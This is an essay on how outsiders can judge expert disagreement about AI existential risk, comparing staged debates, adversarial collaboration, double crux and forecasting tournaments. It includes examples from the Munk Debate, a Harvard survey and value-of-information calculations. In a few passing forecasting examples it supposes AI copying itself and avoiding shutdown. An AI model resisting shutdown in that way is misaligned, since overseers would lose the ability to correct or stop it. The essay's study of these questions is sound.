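# Adversarial collaboration and double crux as alternatives to staged debate on AI risk

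## The formats and the outsider's problem

Experts disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of humanity or a collapse from which it never recovers. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people from opposite ends of that disagreement to work on it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that after eight weeks the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

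People outside the field mostly see this disagreement in staged debates, where speakers defend opposite sides before an audience that often votes. In an adversarial collaboration, by contrast, people who disagree design a test or inquiry together and report the result together. In a double crux, two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. In a forecasting tournament, people make numerical forecasts of future events, and a scorer later checks them. These three formats are slower than a debate and much less fun to watch. The people who use them hope to learn what a disagreement depends on, but it is less clear how much an outsider can learn from them.

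### Who the two camps are

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people for each camp. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Many members of that movement, which is concerned with how to do the most good, regard AI as a leading threat.

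"Skeptic" is a relative term here. One member of that camp wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the label because he considered himself concerned. The low number also partly reflects a strict definition. Short of extinction, a collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and then kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

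### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own in their field, or none that she trusts enough to use, and she lacks the time or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asked whether she can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other.

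Her trouble comes from what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which are claims inside the field whose truth she cannot check. They make up a large part of any expert's argument, and the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A listener may understand every word of the claim that training will give advanced AI systems goals their makers did not intend, and still have no means of telling whether it is true. She has to fall back on indirect signs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

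- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A staged debate supplies mainly the arguments. Goldman thinks these can help even a novice who cannot check them. If one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and the rival never answers hers, the novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from debating skill, but he concedes that a listener can easily confuse the two. An expert may reply quickly and smoothly because she thought through the objections years ago or because she was coached well.

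An audience gets much less of the other four. The moderator reads out credentials, and a speaker may accuse an opponent of having a financial interest. But the audience does not learn how the rest of the field divides, and nobody reviews the speakers' past predictions.

Knowing how the field divides would help only up to a point. Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y stand for the facts that two experts, X and Y, each believe it. The weight of their agreement as evidence is the ratio of how likely it is if H is true to how likely it is if H is false:

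P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last bracket is what the second expert adds. If Y is just as likely to share X's opinion when H is false as when it is true, that bracket equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose X is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. An equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently would raise the ratio from 2 to 4, but even a hundred loyal followers of X would leave it at 2. Goldman adds that people who work in the same field very often take their views from some common third party, so a novice should not assume independence. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle and says that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is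 often a bad idea. Under either view, an outsider to the AI risk debate cannot easily find out whether eleven experts referred by one community amount to eleven opinions or to two or three.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can use them even in a subject she does not know, he argues, because some answers become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A person who is repeatedly right about such things in advance must know something that others do not.

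This scheme works badly for the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The answer will come too late to help anyone who must decide now, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. But many narrower claims about AI will have clear answers by 2030, and novices could use those to build a track record for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on 2030 questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

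### What each format involves

A staged debate has a motion, two sides and usually a vote. In the Oxford style, as Open to Debate describes it in *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, the audience votes on the motion before anyone speaks. The speakers give opening remarks, question each other under a moderator, take questions from the floor and close with two minutes each. The audience then votes again, and the side with the greater percentage change between the two votes wins. The speakers try to move votes, and they do not have to agree on what the motion means or say what would change their own minds. An outsider therefore has only the speeches and the vote result to go on. On June 22, 2023, in Toronto, the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against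 it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). The organizer's page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), reports a 3% swing to the side against. That is a net figure, in which people who switched in opposite directions cancel out.

An adversarial collaboration usually involves two researchers, or two teams, whose theories make different predictions. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol after trying the method on a dispute about how people judge probabilities. The disputants can bring in a trusted colleague as arbiter. They agree on a first experiment, identify results that would change their minds at least to some extent, and say in advance how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter records these predictions and controls the data. Each side may then propose one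 more experiment. Everyone signs a single article, with separate discussions of limited length if serious disagreements remain. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed when they finished, but all three did not regard that as failure. Such an ending is not unusual. When Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects, the most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. All 29 came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so the survey doesn't cover projects that broke down. An outsider can use the joint article to compare the results with what each side expected.

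A self-described outsider called for an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in an online post, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, because it was "not very clear where exactly people disagree". The outsider worried that participants might set out to prove each other wrong, and that both sides might rely so heavily on thought experiments that no evidence could settle anything. The second problem is hard to avoid because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI ends humanity. To address it, the Forecasting Research Institute had its participants search for questions that would resolve by 2030 (receive a definite answer under criteria fixed in advance) and whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100.

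Double crux is a conversation technique for two people who disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it. CFAR's first public explanation called the core concept "fairly settled" while its instructors were still experimenting with how to carry it out. A crux is a claim such that if a person changed her mind about it, she would also change her mind about the main question. A double crux is a claim that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. The reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it, the other believes there are none, and either would change their mind about safety if persuaded about the crocodiles. They can stop arguing about safety and go and look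 for crocodiles. The technique doesn't require the pair to publish their double crux or what they find out about it, so an outsider may see nothing.

Forecasting tournaments are "level-playing-field competitions" that show who gives the more accurate probabilities on which topics (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Anyone from a single volunteer to a team or an algorithm can enter. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency paid for a series in which thousands of volunteers forecast some 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Entrants have to give numbers, which gets rid of predictions too vague to be wrong (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, 2017). A common scoring rule is squared error, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who states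 the probability q scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². That sum is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Outsiders can see the questions, forecasts and scores if the organizers publish them.

A tournament needs many questions because a single outcome can favor the worse forecast. If no AI catastrophe comes by 2100, a skeptic's forecast of 0.12% will score almost zero and a forecast of 20% will score 0.04. If one does come, the scores will be about 0.998 and 0.64. So even if 20% were the right figure, the skeptic would get the better (lower) score four times out of five.

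Organizers can also mix formats. In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree describes an event where two speakers first held a conventional debate on AI regulation. They then had to make the strongest case for each other's position, attack their own arguments and look for a solution that drew on both positions.

### Four tests

One way to judge whether a result depends more on the facts than on speaking skill is to imagine that the two sides had swapped their best speakers. If the outcome would probably have changed, an outsider should give it little weight. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Open to Debate, has observed that the most successful debaters "combine intellectually compelling arguments with an emotional appeal". Because emotional appeal helps debaters win, a novice cannot take a win as a sign of who is right. Eloquence matters less when forecasts are scored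 against later events, though a persuasive participant can still sway the others as they make their forecasts.

People who dislike a result can usually find a reason to discount it. Mellers and colleagues wrote of the "fount of hindsight wisdom" that opens at such moments, and they had the arbiter record predictions so that nobody could later misremember them. The second test is therefore whether the parties commit in advance to what would change their minds. Even before any result comes in, a novice can learn from these commitments which facts each expert thinks the answer depends on. She can also notice when an expert names none.

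The third test is whether the format leaves a record that an outsider can check later. Goldman's eclipse works as evidence because someone wrote down a date and a place. A recording of a debate preserves every word, but debaters make few claims that could turn out false by a given year. The 2023 study did leave a usable record, since anyone can download the participants' forecasts on each crux from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository. But the file lists people under aliases, so an outsider will be able to grade the two camps but not a named expert she later sees on stage.

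Finally, an outsider needs to know who chose the participants. Organizers who seat two speakers on each side make opinion look evenly split, whatever the split among researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute picked the people in its 2023 camps for their strong disagreement, and the two groups differed in profession as well as opinion, so neither median is an estimate of what experts in general believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses as a benchmark a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% to a similar question without a deadline. Their mean was 16.2%, so a minority with much higher estimates must have pulled it up. An outsider who had seen only the two camps would not know that the typical researcher in that survey belonged to neither.

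## What staged debates on AI risk have shown their audiences

### The vote in Toronto

At the start of the Munk Debate in June 2023, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and 33% disagreed. When asked, 92% said the debate might change their minds, which the moderator called a possible record for the series. Von Wendt (2023) reported these numbers soon after the event in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He described himself as heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily.

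In the Munk Debate on AI risk, each of the four speakers had six minutes to open and a brief rebuttal. They then argued freely for about 40 minutes and gave closing statements. The final vote was 64% for the motion and 36% against. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, still won because Munk Debates gives the win to the side that gains support.

The second vote was shaky, though, because the voting system in the hall apparently broke down and the organizers had to collect votes by email afterwards. Nobody outside the organization knows how many people replied. At the end of the video, von Wendt saw a result of 61% to 39%, which the organizers later replaced with 64% to 36%. When the moderator asked for a show of hands, the people sitting behind the stage looked almost evenly split. Munk Debates lists the final swing as 3%, while the blog Global Nerdy has the winners gaining 4%, a difference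 that rounding could explain.

The switch to email matters more. If nobody in the hall had changed their mind, but 80% of the motion's opponents and only 70% of its supporters had answered the email, the second vote would still have come out at 64% to 36%.

Munk Debates later released interviews with all four speakers, but its host had recorded them before the debate, so they contain no reactions to it. Bengio evidently did react, in a comment correcting von Wendt's write-up. Von Wendt had listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. According to the comment, the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop, among researchers who mostly had little or no exposure to work on AI safety. Von Wendt was on Bengio's side and had followed the debate closely enough to tabulate each speaker's position, but he still misunderstood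 Bengio's main number.

### What a change in votes measures

A swing is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. In Toronto the swing from "for" to "against" was 3 percentage points. Assuming the same people voted both times, 3% of the audience could have moved to "against" and nobody the other way. But 36% could also have moved to "against" and 33% to "for", in which case 69% changed sides. Munk Debates (2023) announced six days after the debate that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. To know that, the organizers would have had to link each person's second vote to the first.

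A yes-or-no vote also misses any change of opinion short of switching sides. A listener who arrives almost certain that AI is a threat and leaves only barely convinced has learned a lot, but casts the same vote both times. This may partly explain why the totals hardly moved even though 92% of the audience said they could change their minds.

The Toronto motion included no date or probability, which makes the votes hard to interpret. By von Wendt's account, Tegmark thought the risk was above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A listener who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. So could someone who thought AI would be dangerous without precautions but expected people to take them.

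LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but expected its makers to keep it docile. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. Faster progress than she expected would weaken her argument but not his. The vote combines these two positions, which need to be kept separate to understand what the disagreement depends on.

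Listeners also disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt thought that Bengio and Tegmark had years of research behind them and that LeCun and Mitchell offered little beyond "people have always been afraid of technology". A commenter on the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, and accused Tegmark of attacking straw men. Both were applying something like Goldman's test of dialectical superiority, and each judged that their own side had passed it.

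Smooth argument may also become a weaker sign of knowledge as machines get better at producing it. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model against human experts in Oxford-style debates and reported "strong argumentative competence". A speaker can now prepare rebuttals with help from such a system.

Some recent debates have no before-and-after vote on the motion. In June 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, took on a series of challengers at a conference in Berkeley. As Shapira (2026), in *will ai actually destroy humanity*, lists them, he defended three claims:

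- "godlike" artificial superintelligence is coming soon
- its developers will fail to align the first such systems (give them the goals they intended)
- even with aligned superintelligence, the world would settle into a lethal state

Splitting the question up this way helps an outsider see which step a challenger rejects. But the audience voted only on when to bring in the next challenger, so the votes don't show which step people found weakest. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* give opposed accounts of how fast AI will change the world, and their authors have also debated in public.

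### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares collected much better data on an audience in March 2026, at a public book talk at Harvard rather than a debate with two declared sides. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spent about 13 minutes presenting the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

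Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them.

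The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because they had matched the surveys, they could also count individual changes: 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. If everyone at 40% or above had voted "yes", a vote would have shown an 8-point swing, from 57% to 65%, even though 39% of the group changed their answer.

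How much people changed their views depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
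| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts opened during the event. The bottom row deserves little weight because it covers ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates.

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human goals. That objection may mean more to someone who knows how the models work. A simpler explanation is that people who had read a great deal about AI risk had heard Soares's case before and had already taken it into account in their first answer, while the newcomers were hearing it for the first time.

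The survey's measure of familiarity could also have exaggerated the pattern, because attendees rated their earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who had just been shaken by the talk might well decide that she had known very little beforehand.

The newcomers also became more confident. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose by 0.30 across the whole group and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little about the topic before. People whose estimates went up also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares describe as consistent with belief updating. It is equally consistent with persuasion, whether or not the speaker is right. The newcomers had spent an hour listening to one advocate and a moderator who relayed other people's objections, and they were no better able than before to check claims that require a specialist's knowledge.

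Kestin and Soares acknowledge the study's other limits. People who choose to attend a talk on this book are unusual, and some may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study. The audience's median before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the Harvard question included the assumption about unimpeded companies and was asked more than two years later. Researchers' own views may have shifted in that time. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

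Neither survey included a question about why Soares and his critics disagree. An attendee could have gone from 50% to 70% without being able to name a single claim that the two sides dispute.

### What podcast guests leave unsaid

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for those claims in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and other public figures talk at length with one host. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes released between 2018 and 2026.

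They used language models to break each guest's opinion into a conclusion and the premises that support it. Two models, Claude and DeepSeek, worked on each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs with the source and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types:

- factual: what is true now
- forecast: what will be true
- causal: what leads to what
- definitional: what a word means
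- evaluative: what is good or bad

They also filled in premises that a speaker had left out but needed for the argument to hold together.

On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found a contradiction in 82% of the pairs. They then looked for the clashing premises behind each contradiction. They marked a clash as a root if it would remain after the others were settled, and as derivative if it would disappear once its root was resolved.

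Causal premises accounted for 40.1% of the roots, forecasts for 25.7%, and evaluative premises, which include moral values, for only 11.1%. Koçak and colleagues compared these shares with how often each type of premise occurred in the arguments. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises, so speakers clashed over them more than twice as often as would be expected from that share. Facts about the present made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the roots.

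In this study, Koçak and colleagues compared an interview with LeCun, who had argued against the motion in Toronto, with one with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that an existential risk allows no second chance. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure. These questions are much more specific than whether AI "poses an existential threat", and a researcher could start looking for evidence on them.

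But a disputed premise is a crux only if it could change someone's mind about the main question. In Koçak and colleagues' analysis, LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes. If each route is enough on its own, he could give up a premise in one and keep his conclusion. Only LeCun can say whether he would, and nobody asked him. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that people talking to each other may clear up some differences and discover new ones.

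The method may also miss conflicts over values, because speakers rarely spell their values out and the models had to supply 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues reply that these unstated values did enter the analysis, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion after months of direct discussion. They also found more conflict over values in another debate, about AI companions, where evaluative premises made up a third of the clashes. The adversarial collaboration is the more convincing reply, because people in a long discussion can correct a wrong guess about what they value. A model that fills a gap with a value everyone shares, such as avoiding extinction, could overlook a disagreement about how much risk is worth taking for AI's benefits. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations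 about 196, which supports the extraction but cannot confirm what a speaker privately values.

Koçak and colleagues say that their method gives a bystander "much of the same map" that adversarial collaboration provides, without needing the experts to take part. This seems fair for types of disagreement. But making the map took three language models and thousands of comparisons, and the interviews it was based on are often far longer than a debate. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated, so a listener could hear the whole argument and still miss a claim it depends on.

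### The case for debating in public

Staged debates reach people that slower formats don't. The Munk Debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, and anyone can watch the recording. The Harvard talk reached people who had heard little about the subject, and some of them changed their estimates. Outsiders who don't know that experts disagree about AI risk have no reason to read a long report on why.

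A debate also puts experts under pressure in front of an audience. When Tegmark put the asteroid risk that LeCun had invoked at one in 100 million, listeners could see how far apart the two were. According to von Wendt, they also saw Mitchell decline to give a number. LeCun predicted that language models would soon become obsolete. He gave no date, but listeners can remember the claim and hold it against him as the models keep improving.

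Because the Munk Debate on AI was public, outsiders could criticize its arguments. On MLST's podcast *munk debate on ai commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the arguments largely speculative. They objected in particular to Tegmark's claim that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", because he gave no credible account of how it would lead to extinction. A private process can protect participants from this kind of criticism, as the aliases in the Forecasting Research Institute's data do.

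Some listeners learned to take an opponent more seriously. Von Wendt's opinion of LeCun improved because LeCun recognized how powerful advanced AI could be and admitted that some things must not be done with it. The commenter who preferred LeCun's arguments moved somewhat toward Bengio, whose better points were newer to him. Neither reported changing sides, so a vote would not have shown what they learned.

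Some benefits of public confrontation do not depend on a stage. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker answered in writing with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and, by Alexander's account, objected that in-person debates seem confrontational rather than truth-seeking. Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), but he had wanted the debate so that he could read Pinker's own words back to him in front of an audience and watch him try to defend them.

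He then did much the same in writing, quoting Pinker's 2023 doubt that AI would "improve exponentially" and comparing it with what later models could do. Pinker had weeks to answer, which a debater never gets, and in November he published a long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Readers could check the quotations and take as long as they liked to consider both sides.

The audience for the debate between Alexander and Pinker still had to find the disagreement themselves. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) judged that both men thought AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. In Robbins's view, they still disagreed about what kind of thing AI is. Alexander feared that AI would become much smarter than people, and Robbins thought the two men should have begun by asking "Smarter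 at what?"

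## What counts as a crux and how to measure one

Robbins's question, "Smarter at what?", is a guess about what Alexander and Pinker's disagreement depends on. To test the guess, someone would have to ask each man how the answer would affect his view of the danger. If Pinker became convinced that AI would soon plan and persuade better than any person, and he still saw no great danger, the two must disagree about something else.

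### A claim that would change both minds

A double crux is a second disagreement whose resolution would settle the first for both people. Duncan Sabien's explanation for CFAR uses the example of school uniforms. One person thinks middle school students should wear them (claim A) because rich and poor students could then no longer judge each other by their clothes (claim B). The other thinks B is wishful. B is a double crux if the first person would see no point in uniforms without that effect and the second would support them if they had it.

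Neither has changed their mind yet, and they don't know who is right about class distinctions. CFAR still counts the discovery as progress, because the two now agree on how the questions are connected. Before, he might have spent ten minutes proving that uniforms save parents money, which would not have changed her mind. Now they know what evidence to look for, such as whether poorer students report less teasing after a school brings in uniforms.

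CFAR describes such a pair as sharing two beliefs, that A is true if B is true and that A is false if B is false. Strictly, the definition requires only one of these beliefs from each person. He has to accept that the case for uniforms fails if B is false, and she has to accept that it succeeds if B is true, so settling B would bring them to agree about uniforms.

All of this relies on people predicting their own reactions correctly. Someone who supports uniforms because of B may find, once B is refuted, that he still likes them and has thought of another reason for them.

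### Reasons that come in groups

Many beliefs rest on more than one claim. CFAR mentions people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Such a person would drop the belief only if at least four of the eight reasons failed, so no single reason is a crux. The claim "at least five of these eight reasons hold" is technically a crux, but to check it, the pair would have to investigate most of what the person thinks about the subject. CFAR advises admitting this and carrying on in whatever way seems best. LeCun's three parallel arguments for his conclusion create the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

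Other beliefs depend on several claims all being true. Suppose a woman thinks a used car is a good buy because a mechanic found no faults and the seller has a full service history, and she needs both facts to think so. Each is a crux for her, since she would change her mind if either turned out to be false. Her husband thinks the car is a bad buy and would need to see both confirmed to change his mind. Disproving the service history would change her mind, but confirming it alone wouldn't change his, so only the combined claim is a double crux.

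The two camps on AI risk disagree about whether extinction or survival depends on many things all happening. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their full report on the 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote skeptics who argued that extinction would take many separate steps, each of which could fail. A concerned participant wrote, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must all go right for humanity to survive. In the skeptics' view, refuting one step removes the danger and confirming one proves little, whereas the concerned participant's view implies that a single failure could be enough for catastrophe.

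Combined claims can also make better forecasting questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with AI experts and superforecasters to find events that would change their estimates of the risk. The researchers think most of the very best questions are probably combinations, because adding a second condition with independent information can usually improve a good question at least slightly. Of 25 questions on AI alignment from these interviews, ten joined different themes, eight of them with "and". Joining two weak warning signs with "and" can produce a strong one, but it also makes a "yes" less likely.

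CFAR allows for a double crux that nobody can check. It suggests that the pair then treat B as a new disagreement and look for its crux, C, then for a crux of C, until they reach something they can research or test. For example, two people who disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power might end up at how current models behave when someone tries to shut them off. The final answer settles A only if every claim in the chain is a full crux for the one before. If each answer only makes the previous claim somewhat more likely, they may learn very little about A from the final answer.

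### Putting a number on a crux

The definition of a double crux ignores how likely the crux is to be true. A skeptic might say that she would change her mind about AI if it killed 100,000 people by 2030. That is a crux for her even if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag. They use "crux" for a question whose answer a person expects to change her mind the most, with each possible change weighted by its probability.

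Their measure, the value of information (VOI), builds on the log score, which grades forecasts. A forecaster who gave an event probability p scores log p if it happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Call the ultimate question U and the candidate crux C. Suppose a forecaster gives U the probability p, then learns the answer to C and moves to q. Judged by her new probability, her new forecast has an expected score of q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). Her old forecast has an expected score of q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). The difference is what she gained from the answer:

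KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stayed the same, and it grows as q moves away from p. Because she doesn't yet know how C will turn out, she weights the two possible gains by their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens.

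Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast for the other case follows from these three numbers, because her current 20% must be the weighted average of her two possible later forecasts:

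0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × P(U|not C)

This gives P(U|not C) = 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the divergence is 0.00797 if AI shows the behavior and 0.00267 if it does not, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

That number is easier to interpret as a share of the most she could learn. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would move her forecast to 100% with probability 0.2 and to 0% with probability 0.8. Her expected gain would be 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), or about 0.217. This maximum is called the entropy of U, and it measures her total uncertainty about U. The expected gain from the question about self-copying AI is 2.08% of the maximum, which would place it near the best questions for the concerned group.

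Changing the base of the logarithm changes the raw number but not the percentage. The code for the calculation in Molly's *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) uses base-10 logarithms, although a comment in the code gives the unit as bits. In bits, the same question is worth about 0.015. Molly also identifies VOI with mutual information, which measures how far two events are from being independent. She adds a rule that C must not include U or overlap with how people measure U, because otherwise anyone could get a high score by proposing "U happens and so does something else".

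Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is larger for the second move, at about 0.0015 against 0.00017 for the first. The first move scores higher only when divergence is measured as a share of each person's maximum, at 4.9% against 0.8%.

VOI and the double crux definition can pick out different questions. Suppose the forecaster at 20% also sees a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would raise her forecast to 90%. The disaster is a crux in CFAR's sense because it would move her from thinking catastrophe unlikely to thinking it very likely. The self-copying AI is not a crux, because she would still think catastrophe unlikely whether her forecast moved to 28% or 15.7%. Yet the disaster has a VOI of 0.0025, a little over half that of the self-copying AI. An outsider who wants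 to know what could ever change an expert's mind should ask about red flags like this disaster. VOI is more useful to someone deciding what to watch before 2030.

A question can also have zero value of information (VOI). In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data notes, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI-driven cyberattacks would reach a specified level. She put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3% and would not change it if attacks reached that level, so the VOI is zero. Such zeros may partly reflect rounding, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions and may have ignored small changes.

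The formula also requires the four probabilities to be consistent with each other. In the 2023 study, participants gave three of them and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the fourth. But people often revise their forecast for U while thinking about C. Molly describes starting with a 10% estimate for U, thinking through a related question and arriving at 13%. Molly's version accepts all four probabilities even if they conflict, on the grounds that a question that changed the forecaster's mind must have been informative.

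### How far a skeptic can expect to move

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This limits how much she can expect to change her mind in one direction. Let p be her current probability, and let r be the chance she gives to later holding a probability of at least t. In those cases her later probability is at least t, and in all others it is at least zero. The average is therefore at least r × t. Since the average equals p,

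r × t ≤ p, and so r ≤ p/t

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance (0.001/0.01) to later putting it at 1% or higher. She could assign the full 10% only if she expected her estimate to fall to exactly zero in all other cases. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a man who puts the risk at one in a million. He can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to his estimate ever reaching 0.1%.

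Someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried already. One skeptic in the 2023 study discovered this during a video call. The skeptic had guessed that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upward. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptic then realized that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and decided to raise it tenfold.

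Events can still move a skeptic from 0.1% to 50%, but she can't expect them to. So when she gives little chance to any development by 2030 that would raise her forecast above 1%, this is not a sign of stubbornness, because it follows from her low starting point. That starting point also limits her VOI, whose maximum is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each question's VOI as a percentage of the maximum. Even a small percentage can represent a noticeable change. For example, a person at 1% who would move to 3.37% on a "yes" and 0.41% on a "no", with a 20% chance of "yes", gets about 9.5% of her maximum.

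The same rule leaves concerned forecasters much more room to move down. Someone at 20% could coherently give up to an 80.8% chance of later being at 1% or below, if she expected to become certain of catastrophe otherwise. But a question would have to almost settle whether a catastrophe will happen to move her that far, and questions about the next few years rarely come close, because much can happen between 2030 and 2100.

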